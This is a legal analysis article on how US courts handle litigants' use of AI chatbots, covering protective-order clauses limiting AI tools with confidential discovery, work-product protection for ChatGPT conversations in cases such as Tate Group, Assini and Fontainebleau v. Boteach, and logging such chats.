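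The protective order already limited AI use with confidential documents. A party had to tell the others which tool it intended to use and let them object. It had to use the tool in a secure environment, delete the documents when the case ended, and prevent them from being used to train any tool that was not exclusive to the case. In practice, this allowed only what Mitchell called closed tools. The companies asked her to apply the same conditions to everything produced in discovery, confidential or not, and she agreed.

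A court needs good cause to issue a protective order. The companies argued that it is practically impossible to get a document back once it has been entered into an open tool, meaning a public one that learns from what users enter. That would be a problem if they had produced a privileged document by mistake, and it would prevent deletion at the end of the case. They also cited the chemical industry's status as critical infrastructure and the European Union's data protection law, which applies to Philips and Elementis.

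The residents replied that losing open tools would raise their costs and that the companies had no expert evidence of the risks. Mitchell noted that the residents had not estimated the extra cost and had not answered the argument about deletion. Nobody seems to have tested the companies' technical premise, which is true only of tools that train on users' inputs. Some consumer services let users opt out of this training.

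The residents' best argument was that the protective order let them post the same non-confidential documents on a public website. Mitchell answered that AI tools could make information available on a much larger scale and that the information could not be clawed back. But a document on a public website is also hard to recall, and an AI company could collect it from there for training. The result is odd, because a resident may publish a company memo but may not ask an open chatbot to summarise it.

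That freedom to publish helped the order survive the residents' free-speech objection. Mitchell relied on *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed protective orders that rest on good cause, apply only to pretrial discovery and do not restrict sharing information obtained elsewhere.

Mitchell's better reason was the effect on discovery. Companies in large cases often hand over files that are mostly irrelevant to the dispute. If they expected opponents to upload everything to open AI tools, they might produce less or black out more. In theory, opponents could also post the files on a website, but people are more likely to upload thousands of documents for analysis than to publish them all.

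Mitchell tied the ruling to the risks "in this particular case", especially those involving critical infrastructure and privacy law. Bush warns that a party who asks for the same restriction in a routine contract dispute may look obstructionist.

### Airbnb v. Tillman: access to a local folder

The *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas include a form order with an optional paragraph on AI. The form instructs parties to discuss which AI tools they may use with confidential information. Under the optional paragraph, anyone who submits confidential information to a tool must ensure that they can delete it when the case ends, that unauthorised people cannot see the information or the results, and that the tool runs in a secure environment.

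Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against its trademark claims, adopted a stricter version in March 2026. It required a party to certify each safeguard in writing before submitting confidential information to an AI tool. The main issue in a ruling of 2 December 2026 was whether Tillman had submitted anything. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the ruling in detail.

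Airbnb gave Tillman material including confidential marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert report. In April it reminded him by email of the procedure to follow before "uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. At his deposition in July he said that ChatGPT had helped him draft nearly every document in the case. He insisted that "nothing has been uploaded", because Airbnb's files were on his own hard drive, but he acknowledged that AI had examined the expert report.

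In August, Tillman explained that he used Codex, OpenAI's AI agent, in a desktop workspace linked to his ChatGPT account. He had given it permission to open the folder holding every file Airbnb had marked confidential. Codex can open files without the user pasting their text into a chat. The original files stay on the computer, but Codex normally sends the text it reads to a model on OpenAI's servers. So Tillman may have been right that he never uploaded a file, although OpenAI would still have received text from the documents Codex read.

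Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected Tillman's defence. She had already said in September that she could not "under any read of the English language" accept that giving Codex access to all the documents was not submitting them. Tillman asked her to reword the clause so that a program's intentional retrieval or review of a local file would count as submission. She found the change unnecessary and pointed out that his proposed definition would cover what he had done. Because Codex had read Airbnb's material, the ruling is a weaker precedent for cases where someone gives an agent access to a folder but the agent never opens it.

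Tillman said his account had been at least at the Business level throughout the federal case. That did not help him, because the order required a certificate before he used any tool. He might also have been unable to sign one, since he told Airbnb that he could delete his own copies but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Few customers could certify that, so the *Morgan* clause is more realistic. It requires a contractual right to deletion and written proof of it, but does not make the user vouch for a provider's backups.

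Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it to where his AI tools could not access it, with deadlines running to 31 December. She also ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with its help. Either side may still file objections with the district judge.

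### Other AI clauses

Federal courts have tried several other approaches. Bush describes a complete ban in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* and a clause about rights to data in *United States v. Jackson*, a criminal case. Cimplifi's *Stepping Up to the Plate* (2026) reprints a looser clause from *RMME v. Majestic Steel*.

| Case | Material covered | When a party may use AI with it |
|---|---|---|
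| *Fiorito* | Confidential data | Never, if the tool is a generative AI platform |
| *Warner* | Documents marked confidential | Never |
| *Jackson* | Protected material | When everyone who retains rights to the data has agreed to be covered by the protective order |
| *Morgan* | Confidential information | When the provider's contract restricts training and disclosure and gives a right to deletion |
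| *Jeffries* | Everything produced in discovery | When the tool is closed and the other parties have had notice and a chance to object |
| *Airbnb* | Confidential information | When the user has first certified the safeguards in writing |
| *RMME* | Protected material | When the user believes in good faith that a closed tool restricts access and does not train publicly accessible models |

Bush recommends the complete ban for some cases with self-represented litigants because it is easy to understand. The ban may also be fairer to them than it looks, because it also stops a company's lawyers from using their enterprise tools on the confidential documents. Under the *Morgan* clause, only a side that can pay for a suitable contract can use AI on those documents.

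Cimplifi, a discovery services company, writes that most courts so far have followed *Morgan* in restricting AI use only with confidential documents. Definitions still vary. In *RMME*, an "open" system is one whose code, training data or underlying models are publicly accessible. That definition could include a model downloaded to a litigant's own computer, which is not the kind of tool that worried Mitchell.

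eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) reports that a California magistrate judge, Peter Kang, refused to add an AI clause to the protective order in *Litton v. Roblox* because his standing order already covered AI. But the standing order mainly tells AI users to comply with the protective order, which the defendants wanted to change because it did not address AI. eDiscovery Today reasonably finds his reasoning hard to follow. The refusal makes sense only if an ordinary ban on disclosure already covers AI tools, as Dominguez Braswell thought it might.

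### Why a protected prompt can breach a protective order

Under *Morgan*, entering text into a chatbot does not waive work-product protection but can violate a protective order. In *Warner*, Patti likewise found no waiver but had already barred uploads of confidential documents to AI platforms. Berman, commenting on that ban, guessed that a self-represented plaintiff would be using a free or inexpensive program that does not protect confidentiality.

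The results are consistent because work-product protection keeps a litigant's preparation from her opponent, while a protective order limits who can see the opponent's confidential information. Giving her notes to an AI provider does not waive protection, because the provider is usually not her adversary. But she can breach the order by giving the provider the opponent's documents, which it is not normally authorised to see.

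Suppose the client with the collapsed roof is representing herself, and the builder has given her his price list under a protective order like the one in *Morgan*. She pastes the list into a consumer chatbot with her own timeline and asks where his defence is weakest. Her timeline and question remain work product, so the builder ordinarily can't demand to see them. But she has breached the order by disclosing his prices to the chatbot's provider.

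She may take risks with her own notes, because she is the one harmed if they leak, but she has no right to take the same risk with the builder's prices. Likewise, her upload should not waive any privilege he holds, because waiver depends on the holder's conduct. The companies in *Jeffries* worried that a privileged document produced by mistake might lose protection if an opponent uploaded it to an open AI tool. The opponent's upload alone should not waive the privilege, although it could make the document much harder to keep secret in practice.

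Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) describes *Morgan* and *Jeffries* as practical data-handling rulings that did not resolve the harder questions about privilege and waiver. That is accurate for *Jeffries*, but in *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell decided that using an AI tool does not automatically waive work-product protection.

The two rules are harder to apply separately when a court investigates a breach, because the best evidence of what someone entered may be a prompt that also contains their strategy. Dominguez Braswell avoided the problem by asking first for the name of the tool. Airbnb learned how Tillman had used its documents by asking him at his deposition and by email. If such answers are not enough, a judge can read the disputed prompts in camera and disclose only the parts that show which confidential documents were entered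 into the tool.

Kang's standing order allows for that kind of check. Anyone who uses AI to prepare court documents must keep records that can prove their compliance if the court asks, and the order suggests keeping every prompt submitted to an outside tool. A litigant who follows that suggestion will have evidence that she obeyed the protective order, but also a complete record of her preparation that an opponent may try to obtain.

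## State court rulings in New York and Texas

In early June 2026, state judges in Texas and New York ruled a day apart on whether opponents could obtain a litigant's ChatGPT conversations, and both largely sided with the litigant. State courts have their own discovery rules, so neither judge had to follow *Heppner* or the federal rulings that differ from it.

### Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital

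*Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* (Martínez, 2026) describes the Texas case, *Tate Group Automotive, LLC v. Legacy Automotive Capital, LLC*, which concerns a car dealership buyout. The case is before the Texas Business Court, a trial court for large commercial disputes that opened in September 2024. Kris Tate, the principal of the company that sued, is not a lawyer. He discussed the dispute with ChatGPT while the company had lawyers, and nothing suggests that they had asked him to. The company withheld the conversations as work product.

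The defendants argued that work-product protection cannot cover a non-lawyer's chats with an AI tool, and that Tate had waived any protection by using one. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations in camera before ruling on 3 June, whereas Patti apparently ruled in *Warner* without seeing any chats. Dorfman ordered the company to produce a handful of pages from one document because they were not work product, as Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026) report in *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*. The company could withhold the rest.

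Texas Rule 192.5(a)(1), in South Texas College of Law's *Rule 192.5. Work Product* (1999), covers "material prepared or mental impressions developed" in anticipation of litigation or for trial by a party or its representatives, including its attorneys, employees and agents. The plaintiff was a company, which can prepare for trial only through people, and the rule covers Tate's preparation whether he counts as the party or as its representative. Dorfman found that the rule, on its face, protected the conversations.

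On waiver, he adopted the adversary test from *Warner* and *Morgan* and found that using ChatGPT had not cost the company its protection.

Like the Texas rule, the federal civil rule protects material prepared "by or for" a party, as Schwegmann and Barnes (2026) point out in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*. Some commentators nevertheless think the word "party" makes the Texas rule unusually broad. In the podcast episode *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT*, Kelly Twigger, a lawyer who specialises in electronic discovery, calls the wording an outlier and warns lawyers against relying on the ruling in federal court. The Texas rule does go further than the federal one by covering unwritten thoughts and expressly mentioning employees, but neither difference mattered here, because the chats were in writing and a company's principal will normally be its agent.

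Twigger's warning is therefore too cautious for civil cases. A litigant in federal court can't cite a Texas ruling as authority on the federal rule, but can point out that the judge gave nearly the same words their ordinary meaning.

### How the Texas court treated Heppner

Law firms disagree about how Dorfman treated *Heppner*. Foley describes his ruling as an "express rejection" of Rakoff's reasoning. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) says Dorfman found *Heppner* "inapposite" because the Texas rule governed the question.

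In the passages that the law firm Ogletree quotes from the ruling, Dorfman disagreed with *Heppner* and also wrote that the Texas rules "set forth a different standard". Spencer Fane's account leaves out the disagreement, and Foley's leaves out the separate standard.

The disagreement seems to concern waiver. Both Twigger and Kelly and colleagues read it that way, because the defendants had cited *Heppner* to argue that Tate gave up protection by using ChatGPT. Foley writes that under *Heppner*, sharing material with AI waives work-product protection. But Rakoff never decided that, because he found no work-product protection to waive. So if Dorfman rejected a rule about waiver of work product, the rule came from the defendants' reading of *Heppner*.

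Dorfman's remark about a different standard addresses Rakoff's actual holding, which made protection depend on the lawyer's role. Dorfman could decide that point from the Texas rule alone, without saying that Rakoff was wrong about federal law.

### Limits of the Texas protection

Dorfman had to be satisfied that the conversations were preparation for litigation. Reyes (2026), in *Work Product Is Not for Sale*, explains the test from the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *National Tank Co. v. Brotherton*. A reasonable person in the party's position must have anticipated litigation, and the party must have prepared the material for that litigation.

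Reyes gives the example of a restaurant owner whose cook slips on a wet floor and leaves in an ambulance. Expecting a claim, the owner uses ChatGPT to summarise what happened and list questions for a lawyer. The summary should qualify as work product, even though nobody has sued and the owner has not yet consulted a lawyer about the accident. A routine accident report would not qualify, even if the owner later asked a chatbot to summarise it.

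Even when chats qualify as work product, the Texas rule probably gives a party's own thoughts only its weaker protection. Its strongest protection is for "core work product", which contains the mental impressions, opinions, conclusions or legal theories of an attorney or the attorney's representative. An opponent can obtain other work product by showing substantial need and undue hardship. The defendants might therefore get some of Tate's chats, for instance if the chats recorded something he could no longer remember when questioned. Dominguez Braswell made a similar distinction between parties and lawyers in *Morgan*.

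### The list of documents shared with ChatGPT

Dorfman also ordered the company to disclose "all discovery materials or products" it had shared with ChatGPT, including anything it had received under the protective order. Accounts of this order differ too. Ogletree writes that the company must hand over the materials, while Spencer Fane takes "products" to mean work products, which would force the company to reveal some of the preparation Dorfman had just protected.

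He more likely wanted a list of the materials. According to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* (2026), the company had to identify them by Bates number, the page number that lawyers stamp on documents they produce. The defendants would have had little need for new copies of documents they had produced themselves.

Dorfman reasoned by analogy with *Morgan*, in which the plaintiff had to name the AI tool he had used with confidential documents. But a list of documents can reveal much more about strategy than the name of a popular chatbot. Twigger tells lawyers that an opponent's list shows which documents the opponent thought important, and suggests asking about them at a deposition. The court in *Sporck* protected a lawyer's selection of documents for a similar reason. Tate's list would reveal less if he had uploaded everything he had.

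The order is easier to justify for the defendants' confidential documents than for documents that Tate was free to share with anyone, because the defendants need to know whether their information has left the company's control. Dorfman could have limited the list to material covered by the protective order, as Dominguez Braswell had limited her order about the tool.

He did not decide whether Tate had breached the protective order. He said he would address any violations "if and when they may be shown to have occurred", and urged the parties to amend the order to deal clearly with AI tools.

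### What Tate Group adds

In *Tate Group*, Tate's company had lawyers and he used a consumer chatbot apparently without their direction, but Dorfman still protected most of what he wrote. That ruling does not fit the explanation a judge could have used before June to reconcile *Heppner* and *Warner*, which was that Heppner had lawyers to prepare his case and Warner did not.

The criminal setting of *Heppner* may still explain why its outcome differed, since *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Tate Group* are all civil cases, where the rules expressly protect a party's preparation. The client with the collapsed roof would therefore have a good argument for protection in Texas if she drafted her timeline with ChatGPT on her own initiative, even if she had a lawyer.

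The ruling carries little weight as precedent. Dorfman issued it as a minute entry, a short record of a decision, under a local rule that lets parties raise discovery disputes by letter. The entry states that it is not final, and either side may file a formal motion asking him to reconsider. He also acknowledged that all the case law the parties cited dated from 2026.

### Assini v. Hayward

On 4 June, Justice Rhonda Fischer of the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County decided a dispute over a subpoena to OpenAI. Despite its name, the Supreme Court is a trial court.

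In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), Fred Assini and Jason Napolitano are suing several defendants in a dispute involving a company called Alpha Tech Lending. One defendant, John Recchio, represents himself. The plaintiffs served a subpoena on OpenAI and later amended it. The amended version asked for two kinds of material from Recchio's accounts:

- the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to draft court filings, sworn statements and messages to the plaintiffs or their lawyers,
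- any prompts, uploads and outputs that specifically referred to the plaintiffs, Alpha Tech Lending, the claims and defences, or documents for use in the case.

The plaintiffs wanted to examine the "basis, accuracy and authenticity" of Recchio's claims and defences, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. Recchio called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" and asked Fischer to quash (cancel) it.

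New York's civil procedure statute, the CPLR, requires full disclosure of everything "material and necessary" to a case, but section 3101(d) conditionally protects material prepared for litigation. The person claiming this protection must show that the material was "prepared solely in anticipation of litigation". Substantial need can overcome the protection, as it can under the federal and Texas rules. Another part of the statute absolutely protects an attorney's own work product, but Fischer did not apply it to Recchio.

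The plaintiffs cited *Heppner*. Fischer compared it with *Morgan*, noted that *Heppner* was a criminal case, and found *Morgan* persuasive. She quashed the entire subpoena.

Fischer stated the "solely" test but did not explain how Recchio's chats met it. Prompts he used to draft court filings probably do, since a filing has no purpose outside the case. But a prompt that mentions Alpha Tech Lending could be an ordinary business question, and the second part of the subpoena would have covered it. Fischer did not ask for a privilege log or read any of the chats. Dorfman found unprotected pages when he read Tate's chats, so Fischer may have protected some material that New York law does not. She could have quashed the subpoena as overbroad, but did not give that as her reason.

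She also quoted *Morgan* on whether it is reasonable to expect privacy from a chatbot, which is a weaker basis for protection than *Morgan*'s test of disclosure to an adversary. Later courts can therefore cite *Assini* for its result, but it adds few new arguments about waiver.

### The legal-pad comparison

According to Spencer Fane, Recchio compared using ChatGPT to writing notes on a legal pad or discussing strategy with a colleague, and the court agreed. The comparison does not appear in Fischer's opinion, so a lawyer who uses it should present it as Recchio's argument.

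The comparison to a legal pad is a good argument on the first question in the case, whether the chats were litigation preparation. Someone who lists the weak points in an opponent's case is preparing for trial whether he writes on paper or in a chatbot. The comparison is less helpful on waiver, because the company that makes a legal pad does not keep a copy of what the customer writes. The plaintiffs could subpoena OpenAI only because it might have Recchio's chats.

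The comparison to a colleague deals with that problem better, because a colleague also hears the strategy and could receive a subpoena but is not an adversary.

### Requests to the provider

*Warner*, *Morgan* and *Tate Group* concerned requests made to the litigant. *Assini* extends the protection to copies held by the provider. Without that extension, a litigant could refuse to hand over his prompts, but his opponent could still get them from OpenAI.

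Recchio had to raise the objection himself. A provider has no strategy of its own to protect in the lawsuit and may not know which chats a user wrote for the case. A litigant who misses the chance to object could lose the protection in practice, even if the chats qualify for it.

Recchio had filed two applications to stop the subpoena. Fischer denied the urgent one because he had not filed proof of serving it as the court required, but she granted the ordinary one. She also refused the plaintiffs' request for a court order endorsing the subpoena. OpenAI does not have to provide records "unless a further court order should issue", so the plaintiffs could return with a narrower request or evidence of substantial need.

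### New York's rule on AI in court papers

Fischer criticized Recchio's use of AI, writing that it "frustrates the litigation", a phrase she quoted from an earlier New York decision. She directed him to follow Part 161 of the state's court rules and warned that he might face sanctions if he did not.

Part 161 had taken effect three days earlier, on 1 June. It allows lawyers to use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, according to New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). Lawyers must check their papers and ensure they contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material".

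The notice describes these as duties of attorneys, and Recchio is not an attorney. But NYSBA's *Part 161, "Use of Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) explains that Part 161 also lets judges adopt a rule for parties. LexBlog (2026) quotes the model version, which applies to "every attorney or party" who uses AI to prepare a court paper. Fischer did not say whether she had adopted the model, but with her direction she at least warned Recchio that she would hold him to the same standard.

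The direction is consistent with Fischer's ruling on the subpoena. Part 161 concerns the accuracy of what a litigant files, and a judge can check a citation without seeing the prompt that produced it. If Recchio cites an invented case, she can sanction him for the filing while his drafts remain protected.

### Different answers in Manhattan

Some disputes could go to either the federal trial court in Manhattan, where Rakoff sits, or the branch of the New York Supreme Court there. If the client with the collapsed roof lived in Manhattan and her builder lived in New Jersey, she could sue him in state court, or in federal court if more than $75,000 was at stake. The work-product rule would depend on the court, because federal courts apply their own rule even to claims under state law.

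| | Federal Rule 26(b)(3) | Texas Rule 192.5 | New York CPLR 3101(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preparation it covers | A party's or its representative's | A party's or its representative's | A party's or its representative's |
| Purpose | Because of expected litigation, even if the document also has a business purpose (Second Circuit's test) | For litigation that a reasonable person would have anticipated | Solely for litigation |
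| How an opponent can obtain ordinary material | Substantial need and undue hardship | Substantial need and undue hardship | Substantial need and undue hardship |

All three rules use nearly the same wording on parties, so any difference in Manhattan would come mainly from how judges apply it. Suppose the client has a lawyer and drafts her timeline with ChatGPT without telling him. A federal judge could protect the timeline under the text of Rule 26(b)(3), as in *Morgan*, or follow Rakoff, a colleague on the same court, and order her to hand it over.

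A state judge could instead follow Fischer, who has already chosen *Morgan* over *Heppner*. The client would have a better chance in state court but could still lose, because Fischer's ruling does not bind judges in Manhattan and Recchio had no lawyer. *Tate Group* did involve a party with a lawyer, but it is a Texas judge's provisional ruling on a Texas rule.

The two courts would be less likely to disagree if the client represented herself, because even a federal judge who accepted Rakoff's view of the doctrine could protect a litigant who had no lawyer.

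Federal courts may sometimes protect AI chats that state courts would not, though Spencer Fane presents federal courts as the less generous ones. Suppose the client used the timeline both to prepare her lawsuit and to support a routine claim on her home insurance. Under New York's "solely" test, she could lose the protection because of the second purpose. The Second Circuit's test is less strict. In *Adlman* (1998), the court held that a document prepared because of expected litigation can be work product even if it also helps with a business decision. People often use one long chatbot conversation for several purposes, so this difference could matter more for chats than for a lawyer's memo.

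The choice between state and federal court should matter less for attorney-client privilege. When state law governs a claim, a federal court generally applies state privilege law too, so New York's privilege rules would apply in either court. Neither June ruling decided whether a chatbot conversation can be privileged.

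## Fontainebleau v. Boteach: proving protection document by document

Dorfman separated protected from unprotected chats in *Tate Group* by reading them himself. In October 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Florida put more of that work on the person claiming the protection. The Fontainebleau, a Miami Beach hotel, is suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and author who wanted to withhold all his communications with AI platforms as work product. The judge held that such material can qualify even if no lawyer asked for it, but that Boteach would have to support his claim for each document.

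### The dispute and the chats

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hotel's Defamation Lawsuit Against Rabbi Shmuley Boteach Over Anti-Semitism Allegations* (2025) reprints the hotel's allegations from a court order. After midnight on 2 December 2024, a guest called Boteach a "baby killer" and he answered with anti-Islamic remarks. Within hours he posted an edited video of the argument. Over the following weeks he allegedly made AI videos that appeared to show the hotel's staff celebrating antisemitism, urged guests to cancel their bookings, and said the hotel had barred him for being "too Jewish". The hotel says that it barred him because he was threatening to sue and that he deleted this reason from its letter. CBS News' *Iconic Fontainebleau Miami Beach suing celebrity rabbi after viral video* reports that the hotel also accuses him of demanding a sizable donation to his charity.

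The hotel first sued for defamation and tortious interference in a Florida state court, as The Real Deal's *Jeffrey Soffer’s Fontainebleau Miami Beach sues “America’s Rabbi” for defamation* (2024) reported. The case is now in federal court, where District Judge K. Michael Moore let the defamation claim go ahead in September 2025. Boteach had argued that "too Jewish" was obvious exaggeration, but Moore thought the hotel could prove the statement false.

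By October 2026 the parties were in discovery on damages. The hotel wants punitive damages, which punish deliberate or especially reckless conduct, so Boteach's intentions matter. The magistrate judge let the hotel obtain some of his chats about it and its personnel because they could show whether he meant to harm the company, according to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*.

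This argument for relevance is much stronger than Gilbarco's in *Warner*, because a prompt that Boteach wrote during the alleged campaign could show what he was trying to do. If he had asked a chatbot how to persuade guests to cancel, for instance, the hotel could use the question as evidence of intent. Any prompts he used to make the alleged videos would be part of the conduct the hotel is suing over.

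### The two halves of the ruling

The first half of the 21 October order, as Crowell summarises it, favours people who use chatbots. Rule 26(b)(3) can protect material that a party prepares with an outside AI platform, even if counsel did not direct the work.

In the second half of the ruling, the magistrate judge rejected Boteach's attempt to withhold everything. Boteach may still claim protection for particular documents, but he needs evidence that he prepared them in anticipation of litigation. The judge wrote that a party's use of AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection", so a court has to examine the purpose and circumstances of particular communications.

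The rule protects preparation for litigation and does not mention the software used for it. Using a chatbot therefore can't remove protection from someone's trial preparation or add it to anything else they write.

Boteach's case shows why protection depends on a chat's purpose as well as its date. By the hotel's own account, he was threatening to sue while the campaign was under way, so he could argue that he expected litigation from the first weeks. But not everything he wrote in those weeks would have been preparation for a lawsuit. A prompt asking for a mocking video, for example, has a different purpose from one asking what he would have to prove in court, even if he typed both on the same night.

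Crowell does not report how the magistrate judge treated *Heppner*, *Warner* or *Morgan*. The holding is closest to *Morgan*, in which Dominguez Braswell also required the person claiming protection to prove it but did not require a lawyer's involvement. It conflicts with Rakoff's view that a client's own preparation is protected only if counsel requested it. It agrees with *Warner* that a party's AI material can be work product, but it requires more proof than Patti did when he excused Warner from providing a log. The requests partly explain this difference, because Gilbarco asked only about AI use in the lawsuit, while a search for chats about a hotel could turn up many that have nothing to do with litigation.

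It is unclear whether Boteach had a lawyer when he used the AI tools. If he did, the ruling is a more direct answer to *Heppner* than *Morgan* was, because Morgan represented himself. Either way, the holding as Crowell reports it is not limited to litigants without lawyers.

Earlier in 2026, a Massachusetts judge, Debra Squires-Lee, took the opposite view in the case of a plaintiff who had lawyers. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), he had asked his romantic partner to upload materials to ChatGPT and generate documents, which he argued were preparation for litigation. Squires-Lee distinguished *Morgan* because the plaintiff's lawyers had nothing to do with his decision to use ChatGPT, and she found the case closer to *Heppner*.

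Her ruling is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts civil rule, which, like the federal one, covers documents prepared "by or for" a party. Those words should cover documents that a partner helps prepare at the plaintiff's request. Her approach also makes evidence about individual chats pointless for a client who has a lawyer but works alone, because the judge rejects the client's claim before considering why any document was made.

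### What a party has to prove

Where the Florida approach applies, a party first claims the protection and describes the withheld document, as Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires. The rule's drafters warned in 1993 that a court may treat withholding a document without this notice as a waiver.

For an email, a privilege log usually gives the date, author, recipients, general subject and protection claimed. A chat with an AI tool has no human recipient, so the entry should name the tool instead. An opponent arguing waiver needs to know which company received the text. Under *Morgan*, the name of a popular chatbot is unlikely to be protected.

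Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) recommends that log entries state the basis for the claim and that the user expected confidentiality. It also recommends stating that the chat reflects a lawyer's advice, that the user was working at counsel's direction, or both. The firm published this advice two days after Rakoff ruled from the bench, and it suits a client who has to meet his test. A client who worked alone cannot truthfully claim direction from counsel, and under the Florida ruling does not need to. That client's entry should mainly explain why the chat was preparation for the case.

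A party who claims both protections should give the facts for each. Gunster's *The Burgeoning Framework for AI Privilege and Work Product* predicts that public AI use will "almost certainly defeat" attorney-client privilege. That prediction is too confident given the criticism of *Heppner*, but a litigant who used a public chatbot without a lawyer gains little by labeling every chat "attorney-client privilege."

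A log only describes the claim, so if the opponent disputes it, the party needs evidence, usually a sworn statement from the person who wrote the prompts. The statement should explain when that person first expected litigation and why, and what each disputed chat was for. Records from the time make the statement more convincing. For example, a chat that lists questions for a witness and is dated the day before that witness's deposition needs little explanation. A statement that "all my AI chats concerned the lawsuit" would repeat the blanket claim that failed in Florida.

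The judge can also read disputed chats in camera, as Dorfman did. But a litigant may have hundreds of chats, and reading them all takes time. A log and a sworn statement let the judge read only the doubtful ones, or a sample.

Once the party has proved that a chat is work product, the opponent can still get it by showing substantial need.

### Mixed conversations and an illustration

Logging is harder for chats than for letters because one conversation can run for months and change subject many times. The "document" could be the whole thread or each prompt and reply. Courts have disagreed on the same question for email chains. In *In re Universal Service Fund* (2005), a federal court in Kansas required a separate log entry for each email in a chain, while a federal court in Illinois held in *Muro v. Target* (2007) that the rule did not require this.

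When a chat covers both litigation and other matters, it makes more sense to treat the parts separately. Otherwise, one question about the lawsuit could protect months of unrelated conversation, or one unrelated question could expose all of the litigant's trial preparation.

In this invented example, the client with the collapsed roof ran a small guesthouse in the building. The roof fell in on 3 March 2026. On 20 March she threatened to sue the builder, and on 1 June she sued in federal court, claiming lost income and repair costs. Her lawyer never suggested that she use ChatGPT. The builder asks for her chats about the building and the business, and the judge follows the Florida ruling.

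| Chat | Her log entry | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Draft questions for cross-examining the builder | 14 September 2026. Plaintiff's chat with ChatGPT. Questions for a trial witness in this case. Work product. | She may withhold it. The chat has no purpose outside the lawsuit. |
| Forecast of the guesthouse's income for a bank loan | 9 April 2026. Plaintiff's chat with ChatGPT. Income forecast. Work product. | She must produce it. She already expected to sue, but she made the forecast for the bank. |
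| Thread about repair quotes and notices to guests, with one day's messages on weaknesses in the builder's defence | 2–30 May 2026. Plaintiff's chat with ChatGPT. Messages of 17 May withheld as an evaluation of evidence for this case. Work product. Rest produced. | She may withhold the messages of 17 May, perhaps after the judge has read them in camera. She must produce the rest. |

She would need to say little about the first chat in her sworn statement, because its content makes the purpose plain. The statement could not protect the second chat. She may later use the forecast to prove her lost income, but that would not change why she made it. For the third, she would need to explain what led her to turn to the builder's defence on 17 May. She should also check the later replies, because chatbots take earlier messages into account, and a reply of 25 May about repair quotes might repeat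 part of the analysis she has withheld. She could black out the repeated part and produce the rest.

Splitting the thread does not help if a single prompt has two purposes. Suppose she had asked for one forecast both to give the bank and to support her claim for lost income. Under the Second Circuit's test from *Adlman* (1998), she could not withhold it if she would have made essentially the same forecast without the lawsuit. Her argument for withholding it would be stronger if she had shaped it for the lawsuit, for instance by comparing her losses with and without the builder's delays. Federal courts in Florida can apply *United States v. Davis* (1981), which protects a document only if its "primary motivating purpose" was to help with possible litigation. Under that test, she would probably lose if she mainly wanted the loan, even if she had also adapted the forecast for the case.

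### Whether the log gives away strategy

A litigant could object that a detailed log reveals what the protection is supposed to hide. If the client describes her first chat as "questions about the missing roof inspection of 12 January", the builder learns which weakness she means to attack and has months to prepare an answer. Even neutral entries can be informative, since ten chats on the day after a witness's deposition suggest that the witness said something important.

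The wording of the entry is the easier problem. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), parties must describe documents "without revealing information itself privileged or protected". "Questions for a trial witness" is enough to show why the chat qualifies for protection, without naming the witness or the topic. If the judge needs more, the client can ask to give the details in a statement that only the judge reads.

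Dates are harder to disguise, but courts don't have to require a complete list. The drafters noted in 1993 that itemising many documents may be too burdensome, particularly if a party can describe them by category. The client could list "40 chats drafting questions for trial witnesses, June to October 2026". Unlike Boteach's claim to all his AI communications, her category covers only chats with the same stated purpose, and the builder can challenge the category or ask about particular chats. Since December 2025, the federal rules have also required the parties to discuss early in a case how they will handle their privilege logs, so she could propose listing chats by category before the builder asks for anything.

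A court can also set a cut-off date for logging. The Florida court's local rules generally excuse parties from logging work product they create after the lawsuit begins, so most trial preparation, including the client's draft questions, stays off the log. This would help Boteach less with chats from the weeks before the hotel sued, when the alleged campaign began, and those chats may reveal the most about his intent. If the opponent disputes that a later chat is protected, the party must still prove that it is.

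These measures don't remove the burden. It is heaviest for people without lawyers, who have to sort their own chats and may not know what to write in a log. A judge could start by having them log chats by category, and ask for individual entries and sworn evidence only where the opponent gives a reason to doubt a claim. The hotel had such a reason, because Boteach had allegedly used AI in the campaign itself.

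## Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell: an expert witness's prompts

Boteach and the other civil litigants who claimed work-product protection were parties to their cases, but the prompts in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co.* came from an expert witness's team. On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish of the federal court in Connecticut ordered the plaintiff to disclose them, and District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order on 20 November.

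### What a testifying expert must disclose

Expert witnesses can give opinions in court, which ordinary witnesses mostly cannot. The other side needs to know how an expert reached an opinion to challenge it, and the judge must exclude expert testimony that rests on unreliable methods. Lawyers call a request to exclude such testimony a Daubert motion, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision.

Rule 26(a)(2)(B) therefore requires an expert hired to testify to write a report. Among other things, it must contain

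- every opinion the expert will give, with "the basis and reasons" for it (part i),
- the "facts or data considered" in forming the opinions (part ii).

The party has to provide this report even if nobody asks for it.

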